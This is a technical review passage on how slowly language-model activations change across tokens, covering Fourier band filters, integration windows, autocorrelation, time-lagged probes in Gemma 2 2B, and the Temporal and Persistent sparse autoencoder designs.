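$$f^{(k)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x^{(n)}\cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)k\Big].$$

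Coefficient 0 captures the neuron's average, and higher coefficients capture faster variation. Setting some coefficients to zero and inverting the transform leaves a signal that varies only at the remaining speeds. Tamkin and colleagues divided the coefficients into five bands and trained classifiers on the filtered vectors to predict the part of speech of a word, the function of an utterance in a dialogue (such as an apology or a hedge), and the topic of a newsgroup post.

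| Band | Coefficients | Period in tokens | Task on which it beat the other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, or constant | Topic |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Dialogue function |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |

The periods in the table are calculated from the formula, in which coefficient $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles over the 512 tokens. Tamkin and colleagues list periods four times shorter, down to a single token, but a signal with one value per token cannot complete a cycle in less than two tokens.

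The low band predicted topic much better than the unfiltered vectors did, partly because of the filter itself. The filter keeps only each neuron's average over the passage and a wave that completes half a cycle, so every filtered vector lies close to an average that includes later tokens. SFA rules out such averaging by requiring each output to depend only on the current input. The result shows that the average activation contains the topic, but the topic signal in the unfiltered vectors may still vary from token to token. Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT, giving each band its own fifth of the final layer's neurons, and trained the model further. Topic accuracy rose from 32% to 51% and dialogue-function accuracy from 47% to 54%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%.

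Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured how long a word goes on affecting a unit. They swapped one word in a 600-word passage for another plausible one and recorded how much each unit of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, changed $\Delta$ words later. The average change, relative to the change at the swapped word itself, is the unit's integration window. A mixture of two curves fitted it best:

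$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The second term decays within a few words, while the first, a power law, has a long tail. The weight $c$ of the power law rose from a median of 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. The power law also became flatter, with $a$ falling from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12. At those values, the power-law term falls to 0.9% of its starting height after 100 words in layer 3, but only to 9% in layer 12. The tail also lengthened with depth in Meta's LLaMA, but not in an untrained network, which weighted all earlier words about equally.

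In sequences of five 12-word sentences with punctuation removed, a word's influence in the later layers also dropped where its sentence ended. A timescale measured in tokens is therefore an average over states that end at irregular points in the text.

A signal can have a long integration window and still change quickly. For example, if a unit encodes whether the number of commas so far is odd or even, each comma affects it for the rest of the text, but its value flips at every new comma. Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured how long inputs affect a model's activations, but we need the autocorrelation to tell how long the activations stay similar.

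### Autocorrelation grows with depth

Cagnetta and Acevedo computed the layerwise autocorrelation introduced earlier, using the last token of each text as the fixed reference. They tested five models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on two English datasets, The Pile and WikiText. Deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation at any given lag. This ordering was clean in the Gemma and Llama models, but some layers' curves crossed in Pythia. The shallowest layers lost their autocorrelation within a few tokens, while in the deepest layers it stayed flat to the end of the context.

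They then looked for the source of this persistence in SAE features, which they treat as proxies for what the text is about. A feature's persistence is the average number of consecutive tokens on which it is active. Among the 1,000 most active features of each layer, persistence also grew with depth, mostly over the first half of the network. Across layers, it correlated with the autocorrelation summed over all lags, with coefficients between 0.5 and 0.93 depending on the model, the corpus and the choice of mean or median. The controls are more important evidence than these coefficients, because any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers.

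Controls have to separate slow changes within a text from differences between texts. Suppose a feature fires on a random half of the tokens in botany texts and never elsewhere, and half of the texts are about botany. Its runs last only two tokens on average, but its autocorrelation is 1/3 at every nonzero lag because any two tokens in the same text share a subject. Shuffling the tokens within each text leaves this autocorrelation unchanged, and subtracting each text's mean removes it.

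Much of the long tail in real models behaves like this feature. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, the autocorrelation of Gemma 2 2B's activations stopped decaying with lag and became a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. Apart from a correction below 0.01, the plateau's height is the average squared length of the text's mean activation, and subtracting that mean removed the plateau. So the flat tail in the deepest layers is an offset that all the tokens of a text share. The mean may well encode the topic, so Cagnetta and Acevedo do not dismiss the offset as an artefact. But a constant offset contains no information about order, and texts of a few hundred tokens are too short to distinguish it from a signal that would change after a few thousand.

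With the mean subtracted and the order left intact, the summed autocorrelation grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Its correlation with feature persistence rose in most cases (from 0.86 to 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B on The Pile), but its correlation with mean persistence fell for Gemma 2 9B (from 0.60 to 0.54).

Shuffling also shows how much of a feature's persistence is due to chance, since a feature that is active often will have longer runs in any order. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence rose with depth from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 when the text was in order, but stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 after shuffling. Frequent activation alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, though even in the deep layers a feature lasts less than two tokens on average. Part of the reason is that SAEs switch features off when they fall just below a threshold. Bridging one-token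 gaps lengthened mean persistence by 10 to 44%, depending on the layer. With the gaps bridged, the longest-lasting features persist for tens of tokens, though fewer than 1% in any layer average more than 25.

Slow variation also had a larger share in the middle layers than at the output in a different measurement, made on an English model. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical 5/3 Spectral Scaling in Contextual Representations of Language*, took texts of 1,200 tokens in Chinese, English, German and Japanese and computed the power spectrum of the steps $x_{t+1}-x_t$, which is their variance at each frequency $f$. In the final layer, the spectrum rose as $f^{5/3}$ for periods of roughly 10 to 100 tokens. Taking differences multiplies a spectrum roughly in proportion to $f^2$ at low frequencies, so the steps of a signal without memory would have a spectrum rising as $f^2$. Dividing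 by $f^2$ gives $f^{-1/3}$ for the activations themselves, or about twice as much power at a period of 100 tokens as at a period of 10. The 5/3 law disappeared when Yang and colleagues shuffled the vectors, and word vectors that ignore context did not show it. For English they used a GPT-style model, and the exponent fell to about 1.5 in its middle layers, which is the larger share of slow variation. The German and Japanese BERT models showed no such dip.

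### What the ablations measure

Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed features and recomputed the autocorrelation. They chose long runs of persistent features in the deepest layer for which an SAE was available. At every token of a run except the last, they projected the activation off the feature's writing direction, and then compared those tokens with the untouched last one. The percentages below are for The Pile:

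| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control | One persistent feature, reference just after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9 | −7.5 | −58.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2 | −6.2 | −53.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2 | −18.0 | −43.7 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4 | −5.6 | −68.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8 | −20.3 | −65.8 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

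In this ablation, the model does not run again after the writing direction is removed from its activations. If $\phi_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $d$ is the unit-length writing direction, the removal changes the dot product between tokens $t$ and $e$ by exactly $-(\phi_t\cdot d)(\phi_e\cdot d)$, so the table shows how much of the existing similarity lies along $d$. An average direction in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B would account for 0.04% of the similarity, and one persistent feature accounts for about ninety times as much.

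The control is weaker than it looks because its feature is active at the start of the run but not throughout, so it contributes little to a product that depends on both tokens. Removing it also removes less of the activation, a median of 0.29% of the squared length in Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, compared with 1.2% for the persistent feature. That fourfold difference alone cannot explain a drop from 3% to almost nothing.

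The last column uses the token after the run, where the feature is off, as the reference. In Pythia, about two thirds of the effect remains, so most of the similarity along that direction does not depend on the feature being active. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the similarity depends on the feature being active.

Removing every active SAE feature leaves between a third and a half of the autocorrelation in most cases. Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this to imperfect reconstruction. What the SAEs miss is evidently persistent too, and a method that works on the raw activations might find it.

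### Slow directions in one layer of Gemma 2 2B

A preliminary 2026 experiment, published as an informal write-up to collect objections before a larger run, searched raw activations for slow structure. It used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 C4 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The experimenter fit 256 time-lagged probes, using the version of TICA that sums the lagged matrices over several lags, and compared them with 256 principal components and 512 random directions. The fit used 4,000 documents. The experimenter measured timescales on the other 1,000, after subtracting each document's mean from the signal.

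The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the time-lagged probes, compared with 1 token for random directions and for principal components. Shuffling the tokens within documents reduced the probes' timescale to 1 token, so the words a document contains cannot explain the result on their own.

The timescales were very uneven. Thirty-one directions account for about 80% of the total amount by which the probes' timescales exceed the median for random directions. These 31 are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are not copies of a smaller set. The number depends on which probes were in the pool, so it can't be taken as the dimension of anything in the model.

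The experimenter next drew 512 random directions from the space that the 31 span, to test whether the whole subspace is slow or only its special axes. Their median timescale was 25 tokens, and all 512 exceeded the 95th percentile of random directions in the full layer. Directions drawn from the span of the top 31 principal components had a median of 1.5 tokens. Much of this follows from the earlier finding, since a mixture of uncorrelated slow signals is itself slow, but the test also showed that the slowness held on documents not used in the fit.

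Inside the subspace the gradient is steep:

| Directions mixed | Median timescale (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Slowest 1 | 492 |
| Slowest 3 | 201 |
| Slowest 8 | 87 |
| All 31 | 25 |
| Ranks 17–31 only | 14 |

By the experimenter's count, the persistence is concentrated in about five effective dimensions. A timescale of 492 tokens is nearly half the length of a document, so there are few independent stretches from which to estimate it. A steady drift with position would produce a similar timescale.

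Since only attention moves information between positions, the experimenter compared the slow directions with the space into which attention blocks write. The overlap was larger than for random directions, even after subtracting the overlap with a set of principal components of the same size. The evidence for the late MLPs was weaker. The experimenter does not claim that attention maintains the slow state. The comparison is also limited because the probes are reading directions, whereas attention outputs occupy writing directions, and the two can differ greatly.

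To see what the directions encode, the experimenter looked for stretches of at least eight tokens on which a direction's signal stayed in its top 5%. Random directions in the slow subspace had such stretches in a median of 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for random directions in the span of the top 31 principal components. A direction's passages mostly shared a register, subject area, page format or source, with legal and privacy boilerplate one recurring type, but some shared only web-scraping artifacts. The experimenter calls these labels exploratory. They are based on pattern-matching summaries of the extreme passages for ten sampled directions per family.

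### Why does deleting the top principal components destroy persistence?

Projecting the slow directions out of the activations reduced the timescales of a second set of time-lagged probes, fitted on other documents, almost to zero. This does not prove that the deleted directions held all of the persistent structure. The second set estimates the same reading directions as the first, and in the two-signal example, projecting out a reading direction reduced the probe's output to zero while the slow signal remained in both coordinates. Fitting new probes after the deletion would settle whether persistent structure remained, but the experimenter did not do this.

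Deleting the same number of top principal components worked just as well, while deleting 256 random directions had hardly any effect. Yet only 9% of the squared weights of the 31 slow directions lie in the span of the top 31 principal components. This small overlap leaves unexplained how deleting the principal components can destroy the slow directions.

The experimenter attributes the slowness to relations between components. Suppose a slow signal with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 supplies one sixteenth of the variance of each of 16 principal components, and the rest is noise. Each component then has an autocorrelation of only 0.06 and looks fast. The right weighted sum of all 16 recovers the signal, with its autocorrelation of 0.95. Almost all of that 0.95 comes from correlations between one component at one step and a different component at the next.

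This is correct, and it explains why no single component needs to look slow. But one result in the write-up is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that none does. The first principal component lies entirely within the slow subspace and accounts for 3.2%, or 1/31, of the subspace's squared weights, so it was probably one of the selected probes.

The explanation doesn't account for why deleting the *top* components matters so much more than deleting random ones. I think the reason is how one measures overlap. A probe can be written as $w = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The squared weight $a_i^2$ determines the overlap, but the component contributes $a_i^2\sigma_i^2$ to the variance of the probe's output. In the two-signal layer, the reading direction $(1,-3)$ has 0.08% of its squared weight on the first principal component,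 but that component supplies 8% of the output's variance.

If the probe's output was a pure slow signal before the deletion, and the surviving components supplied a share $\beta$ of its variance, then the slow signal makes up a share $\beta$ of the variance of the new output. If the rest is fast, the autocorrelation at long lags is about $\beta$ times its old value. When the timescale is defined as the lag at which the autocorrelation drops below $1/e$, it falls to about one token once $\beta$ is below 0.37, even though some of the slow signal remains.

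In the Gemma deletion test, the three sets were of equal size and the random one had 256 directions, so the relevant overlap for the calculation appears to be the 52% with the top 256 components. $\beta$ drops below 0.37 if those components have an average variance only 1.6 times that of the remaining 2,048, and it is 0.08 at ten times the variance. The experimenter describes this residual stream's variance as concentrated in its leading components, so one should expect the collapse. The write-up gives the overlap of weights but not the contributions to the output, so this remains a prediction, though it would be easy to check.

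### Held state or live variable

The experimenter's main open question is whether these signals are held states, such as one that stays high through a page of legal boilerplate, or live variables, such as a running count, a proof state or an intermediate conclusion. A live variable's value would change while the direction used to read it stayed the same. On C4, the slow directions look like held states. The experimenter says timescale would be a less exciting measure if these directions turn out to track only the register of the web page.

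The timescale measurement first subtracts each document's mean, so it can't detect a state that stays constant throughout a document. The directions that scored as slow must therefore vary within documents. Consistent with this, the selected directions had almost five separate long stretches in each document where they had any. A page with a menu, an article and a copyright notice would produce that pattern. "Held" here means held for a passage, and the topic of a whole document may lie partly in the mean that was subtracted.

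The proposed test regresses each slow signal on a labelled running quantity in texts such as multi-step proofs or long programs. A signal that follows the running value is a live variable, while one that follows only a fixed property of the document is held state. The experimenter also plans to shuffle whole sentences and paraphrase the text, because clusters of similar words can make a direction look persistent in C4.

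Even a clear negative result would have limited scope, because not all live variables change slowly. A count of the chapters read so far changes slowly, but the comma unit that flips between odd and even is also a live variable, and a ranking by slowness would not put it near the top.

The experiment covers one model, one layer and one corpus. The experimenter looked at the test documents before fixing the rule for deciding whether the subspace was slow, and so treats the test results as exploratory and the 500 validation documents, which gave nearly the same numbers, as the independent check. The experimenter expects other models to have a slow subspace too, oriented differently for each corpus, but has not yet tested this.

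## Can individual features be given their own timescales?

The linear methods return at most as many signals as the layer has coordinates, and every signal has some value at every token. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are smaller units. Most are off at any given token, and people can often name what activates a particular feature. If some of these features are slow, they divide the slow component into parts that people can name. Two SAE designs aim to produce such features. Temporal SAEs, by Bhalla and colleagues, reserve a group of features for lasting content before training starts. Persistent SAEs, by Luo and colleagues, learn a decay rate for each feature during training.

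### Why ordinary features follow the token

A standard SAE trains on single activations in shuffled order, so it ignores the order of tokens, as PCA does. Its sparsity constraint also works against learning lasting content. Suppose the activation at the word "leaf" in a botany chapter is $t + 3w$, where $t$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors representing the topic and the word. An SAE that may use only one feature leaves a squared error of 1 if it uses $w$ and 9 if it uses $t$, so it learns the word. With a large dictionary, it can remove the error entirely by learning a feature that points along $t + 3w$ and fires only on "leaf" in botany texts. The topic then has no feature of its own and is spread across many features, one for each common botanical word, each active for one token.

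*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that seems to mark backtracking in a chain of reasoning but may really mark the word "wait". If so, it fires on a request to wait by the entrance, but not when a traveller turns back from a blocked road and the text doesn't contain the word.

Bhalla and colleagues also consider whether language models encode little beyond surface patterns, but think a flaw in the method is more likely. The slow directions in the raw activations of Gemma 2 2B support this view.

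### A slow group fixed in advance

Temporal SAEs start from a model of how a speaker produces language. The speaker chooses each token based on the earlier tokens, high-level variables such as intent and subject, and low-level variables such as a word's grammatical gender. Bhalla and colleagues require the high-level variables to stay nearly constant over a sequence. They also assume that these variables alone can reconstruct the activation to within a small error, so that the low-level ones add only detail. This second assumption is strong. In the two-signal layer discussed earlier, the slow signal supplied 1 of the 11 units of variance, so a group of features that reconstructed that layer well would have had to include the fast signal.

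The design follows the assumptions closely. The first 20% of about 16,000 features form the high-level group, whose activations at position $t$ make up a vector $z_t$. The other 80% form the low-level group. Training requires the high-level group to rebuild the activation by itself, and the whole dictionary to rebuild it as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \|x_t - (W_H z_t + b)\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \|x_t - (W_{\mathrm{dec}} f_t + b)\|^2,$$

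where $W_H$ contains the writing directions of the high-level features. Low-level features can therefore reduce the error only by supplying what the high-level group leaves out. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design with nested dictionaries, already use this pair of losses. A Matryoshka SAE with the same 20:80 split is thus a good control, since it has the groups but no term that involves time.

Bhalla and colleagues then add a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the corpus. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$ and those at the earlier token of pair $j$. The loss is

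$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac1N\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

In the sum on the left, the numerator contains the similarity between a token and its own predecessor, and the denominator adds up its similarities to all $N$ predecessors in the batch. The sum falls when a token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the others. The sum on the right is the same comparison in the other direction, between each earlier token and all the later ones. The total loss is the two reconstruction errors plus $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}}$, with $\alpha = 1$ in all the main experiments.

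The denominators prevent the high-level features from becoming constant. SAE activations are never negative, so each $s_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 pairs, each sum equals 6.91 if all the activations are identical, and 5.91 if every token matches its own predecessor perfectly and no other. Over this narrow range the loss is nearly linear, and Bhalla and colleagues derive the linear approximation in an appendix. Leaving out constants, the approximation for either sum is the average similarity over all combinations minus the average similarity of true neighbours. A feature that is always on raises both averages equally, so it does not lower the approximate loss. The true-neighbour average thus takes the place of the step size in SFA, and the average over all combinations replaces the constraints on variance and correlation.

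This loss favours any property that neighbouring tokens share and unrelated tokens lack, such as topic or page format. Position in the text could also qualify, because adjacent tokens have nearly the same position and tokens from different pairs usually do not.

### What the contrastive loss changed

Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from The Pile and an average of 20 active features per token. Their comparisons included the Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, a standard design that keeps the largest activations across a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

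They tested the features with probes on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes used the last 20 tokens of each question to predict the subject (a stand-in for semantics), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Each probe used 1, 5, 10, 20 or all of the features. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on subject and question identity, and lost little or nothing on part of speech.

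The result on subjects is more informative than the result on question identity. The contrastive loss directly favours features that identify a passage, so the features were trained for something close to question identity. But the loss treats two biology questions as unrelated passages and pushes their features apart. The high-level features still group questions by subject, which suggests that they encode something about the content.

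The groups are less cleanly separated. Probes found more semantic and contextual information in the high-level group, but about the same amount of syntactic information in both. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the overlap in syntax to the nested losses, which make the high-level group reconstruct the whole activation, including syntax.

The smoothness measure takes each feature active in a sequence, finds its largest jump between two neighbouring tokens, and divides that jump by the distance the activation itself moved. The results are averaged over features and sequences, and lower scores mean smoother features. In Gemma, the Temporal SAE's high-level group scored 0.10 and its low-level group 0.15, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for the Matryoshka SAE. In Pythia the scores were 0.09 and 0.17, compared with 0.12 and 0.13. A wavelet-based measure, which compares rapid with gradual variation,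 separated the Temporal SAE's groups in Gemma further, at 3.9 and 14.0. Over the whole dictionary, however, the Temporal SAE was about as smooth as the others (0.13 in Gemma, against 0.14 and 0.13), so the contrastive loss mostly sorted smooth and rough features into different groups.

Temporal SAEs explained 94% of the variance in Pythia and 75% in Gemma, only one percentage point less than the BatchTopK SAE in both models. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the loss to video, describes the loss's weight as controlling a tradeoff between faithful reconstruction and the content that the researcher wants, because both goals rely on the same few active features. Training also takes more memory because it needs a second activation for every token.

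Several variants on Pythia show how much the outcome depends on choices made beforehand. The numbers are changes in the accuracy of probes that read five features:

| Variant | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner token drawn from up to about 25 positions back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of all features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of all features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
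| Squared difference between neighbours in place of the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Choosing a more distant partner corresponds to using a longer lag in TICA. It improved identification of the question but worsened identification of grammar, and it did not improve identification of the subject. The squared difference is SFA's objective without its constraints, and it performed worst on lasting content.

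Wang and colleagues later trained a Temporal SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128. They tested whether a passage's features could identify the neighbouring passage of the same document when the two share few words. With the Temporal SAE, the right passage was among the top five candidates 64.1% of the time, the best result for any SAE that encodes single tokens. An SAE that encodes a passage's average activation and predicts its neighbour's reached 77.0%. When Wang and colleagues removed the tell-tale words from examples of backtracking, the Temporal SAE detected fewer than 5% of them, while an SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages detected 66%. They attribute this to the Temporal SAE's target, which is still the individual token with all its surface detail, even though the contrastive loss changes how features relate across tokens. However, averaging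 gives only one set of features per passage, so it cannot show where in the passage a state begins.

### Do ordinary features persist anyway?

Luo and colleagues started by asking whether features without any temporal training persist. They took ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same layers of Pythia and Gemma. Let $d_j$ be the unit-length writing direction of feature $j$, and $p_{j,t} = d_j^\top x_t$ the projection of the activation onto it. The persistence of the feature at lag $\tau$ is

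$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t+\tau}\mid f_{j,t}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}[p_{j,t}]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\mid f_{j,t}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}[p_{j,t}]}.$$

If the projection averages 2 over all tokens, 10 on tokens where the feature is active, and 4 on tokens sixteen positions later, then $R_j(16) = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$. The feature does not have to be active at the later token, so the measure can detect a signal that has dropped below the SAE's threshold.

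The control documents were spliced together from sentences of different documents, with no two adjacent sentences from the same source. This preserves word order within each sentence but removes the shared subject. Persistence decayed roughly as a power of the lag, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in spliced ones. At those rates, persistence at lag 100 is 23% of its lag-1 value in a real document and under 2% in a spliced one. In real documents, persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens.

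The comparison shows that something about the document outlasts the sentence, but not that the feature itself does, for two reasons. First, $R_j$ measures each projection against the average over all documents, so it counts a constant offset within a document as persistence, and such offsets made up much of the autocorrelation in deep layers. Second, $R_j$ uses the writing direction $d_j$ to read the signal. In the two-signal layer, projecting onto the slow signal's writing direction returned $s+3f$, and in a real layer the projection will also include any other signals that overlap with $d_j$.

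In a companion experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether past activations help reconstruct the current ones. They left the SAE unchanged and added to each reconstruction the feature activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per feature. At lag 1, this removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. Activations from spliced text removed none. The fitted weights were positive for 76% to 91% of features, depending on the model and the SAE. The effect is therefore real but very small, and it varies by feature, which is the reason they give for learning a separate coefficient for each.

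### A decay rate for every feature

A Persistent SAE computes a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ for each feature as an ordinary SAE does, and feeds it into the decaying state described earlier,

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\,h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t},$$

which starts from zero at the beginning of each sequence. The decoder rebuilds $x_t$ from the states $h_t$, not from the activations. The factor $1-\lambda_j$ makes the state a weighted average of past activations, so under a constant activation it settles at that activation whatever the value of $\lambda_j$.

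Take a feature with an activation of 10, and compare $\lambda=0.5$ with $\lambda=0.99$. In one case the feature fires at token 1 only, and in the other at every token:

| Token | Fires once, λ = 0.5 | Fires once, λ = 0.99 | Always on, λ = 0.5 | Always on, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.100 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.099 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.098 | 8.75 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 9.99 | 0.96 |
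| 100 | 0 | 0.037 | 10 | 6.34 |

With $\lambda = 0.99$, a single activation decays slowly but enters the state at only a hundredth of its strength, and a feature that stays on takes 69 tokens to reach half of its final value. A slow feature must therefore fire strongly or often to contribute much to the reconstruction. Its state also lags when the text changes subject.

Training sets $\lambda_j$ by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, with no term that favours slowness. Let $r_t = x_t - \hat x_t$ be the error and $w_j$ column $j$ of the decoder matrix. Differentiating gives

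$$\frac{\partial \|r_t\|^2}{\partial \lambda_j} = -2\,(r_t^\top w_j)\,\frac{\partial h_{j,t}}{\partial\lambda_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_{j,t}}{\partial\lambda_j} = h_{j,t-1}-a_{j,t}+\lambda_j\frac{\partial h_{j,t-1}}{\partial\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has just stopped firing, so $h_{j,t-1}$ exceeds $a_{j,t}$ and a larger $\lambda_j$ would leave more in the state. If the network's activation still contains the feature's direction, the reconstruction is too small along $w_j$, so $r_t^\top w_j$ is positive and gradient descent raises $\lambda_j$. If the direction is gone, the leftover state makes the reconstruction too large along $w_j$, and gradient descent lowers $\lambda_j$. Training adjusts an unconstrained number $l_j$ and sets $\lambda_j = 0.999\,\sigma(l_j)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1. This keeps $\lambda_j$ below 0.999, so every state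 eventually decays.

Luo and colleagues used the same two layers, dictionary size and sparsity budget as Bhalla and colleagues. They trained the Persistent SAE on contiguous sequences of 256 tokens and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on shuffled single tokens, using about 500 million tokens for each. The coefficients add only 16,384 parameters, whereas the attention module that Lubana and colleagues use to predict the slow part of an activation has about a billion.

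### How slow are the slow features?

Most coefficients were small. In Pythia-160M, the median was about 0.14, and 90% of the features lay between roughly 0.03 and 0.46. Five ways of initialising the coefficients gave medians from 0.134 to 0.142. Training on sequences of 32 to 512 tokens moved the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. When all features had to share one coefficient, it settled at 0.04, which is close to no memory.

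After a single activation, a state with $\lambda = 0.46$ falls to $1/e$ of its value in 1.3 tokens. The highest coefficients among the examples that Luo and colleagues list are 0.70 for Pythia and 0.92 for Gemma, which give 2.8 and about 12 tokens. These times are much shorter than the 492-token timescale of the slowest direction that time-lagged probes found on the same layer of Gemma. A probe's timescale measures how long a signal lasts in the network, whereas $\lambda_j$ measures how much it helps the SAE to carry a feature forward, given that the network recomputes its state at every token and the encoder can detect the feature again. A high coefficient also has a drawback, because a feature with $\lambda = 0.9$ passes on only a tenth of its current activation. It is therefore safer to read the coefficients as a ranking than as timescales.

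Luo and colleagues call the top 1% of features by $\lambda_j$ slow and the bottom 50% fast. Three of the five slow features they list for Pythia do not fit this definition, because their coefficients are 0.37 or 0.38, below the 95th percentile of 0.44 reported for the same model.

Across ten models, the median coefficient rose with model size, from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more features to long contexts, but did not test this. Or a dictionary of fixed size may reconstruct a larger model less well, so that information from earlier tokens helps more. Results for their two main models are consistent with this second explanation. The Persistent SAE explains 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, and the share of the state carried over from the previous token is about half in Pythia and two thirds in Gemma.

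### Reconstruction, smoothness and interpretability

Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs for the comparison. In the table, slow and fast mean the top 1% and bottom 50% in the Persistent SAE, and the high-level and low-level groups in the Temporal SAE. A single number in a row applies to all features. Lower smoothness scores mean smoother features.

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness (slow / fast) | Interpretability (slow / fast) |
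|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| | Temporal | 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| | Persistent | 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.84 / 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| | Temporal | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| | Persistent | 0.73 | 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.89 |

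The Persistent SAE achieved equal reconstruction with many more non-zero states than the other designs. Its decoder reads all of them, including leftovers from earlier tokens, which bring the number to 476 per token in Pythia and 560 in Gemma, compared with about 20 in the other designs. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries at each token, the Persistent SAE explained 92.1% of the variance in Pythia, against 92.9% for BatchTopK, and 68.9% in Gemma, against 71.7%. The smaller states therefore add little to reconstruction, though without them the Persistent SAE falls slightly behind BatchTopK.

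### Was the slow state found or imposed?

The smoothness scores of the Persistent SAE are weak evidence that its slow features track anything slow. Rearranging the update gives

$$h_{j,t}-h_{j,t-1} = (1-\lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t}-h_{j,t-1}),$$

so a large $\lambda_j$ shrinks every step. If the activation were pure noise, with no relation between one token and the next, the state would still have a lag-1 autocorrelation of exactly $\lambda_j$. SFA does not allow such averaging.

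Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness is partly built in, and they measured how much. In Gemma, the state of the slow features scored 0.03 (lower is smoother), but the activations that feed it scored 0.26, rougher than the features of any baseline. In Pythia, the two scores were 0.05 and 0.21. So the features that the Persistent SAE ranks as slowest fire erratically, and their state is smooth because of the averaging.

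A high-level feature in a Temporal SAE, by contrast, reads only the current activation, so if it stays steady over a passage, the network must have kept the relevant information available at each token. But the training objective rewarded steadiness, and the result may be fragile. In Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues found the high-level group smoother than the low-level group, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17 (lower is smoother). Luo and colleagues used the same layer, dictionary size and 20:80 split in their replication but found the reverse, with scores of 0.18 and 0.11, and did not comment on the reversal. The two teams obtained identical scores in Gemma.

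Better evidence for the Persistent SAE comes from the persistence $R_j(\tau)$, which the SAE's averaging cannot affect because it depends on the network's raw activations and not on the states. Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five equal groups by $\lambda_j$, and groups with larger $\lambda_j$ had higher persistence at every lag in both models. Training had assigned larger coefficients to directions along which the network's own activations persist, although the loss has no term for persistence. The same measure did not clearly separate the high-level and low-level groups of the Temporal SAE. The caveats about $R_j$ apply here too, so the ranking may partly reflect which features mark properties of the whole document.

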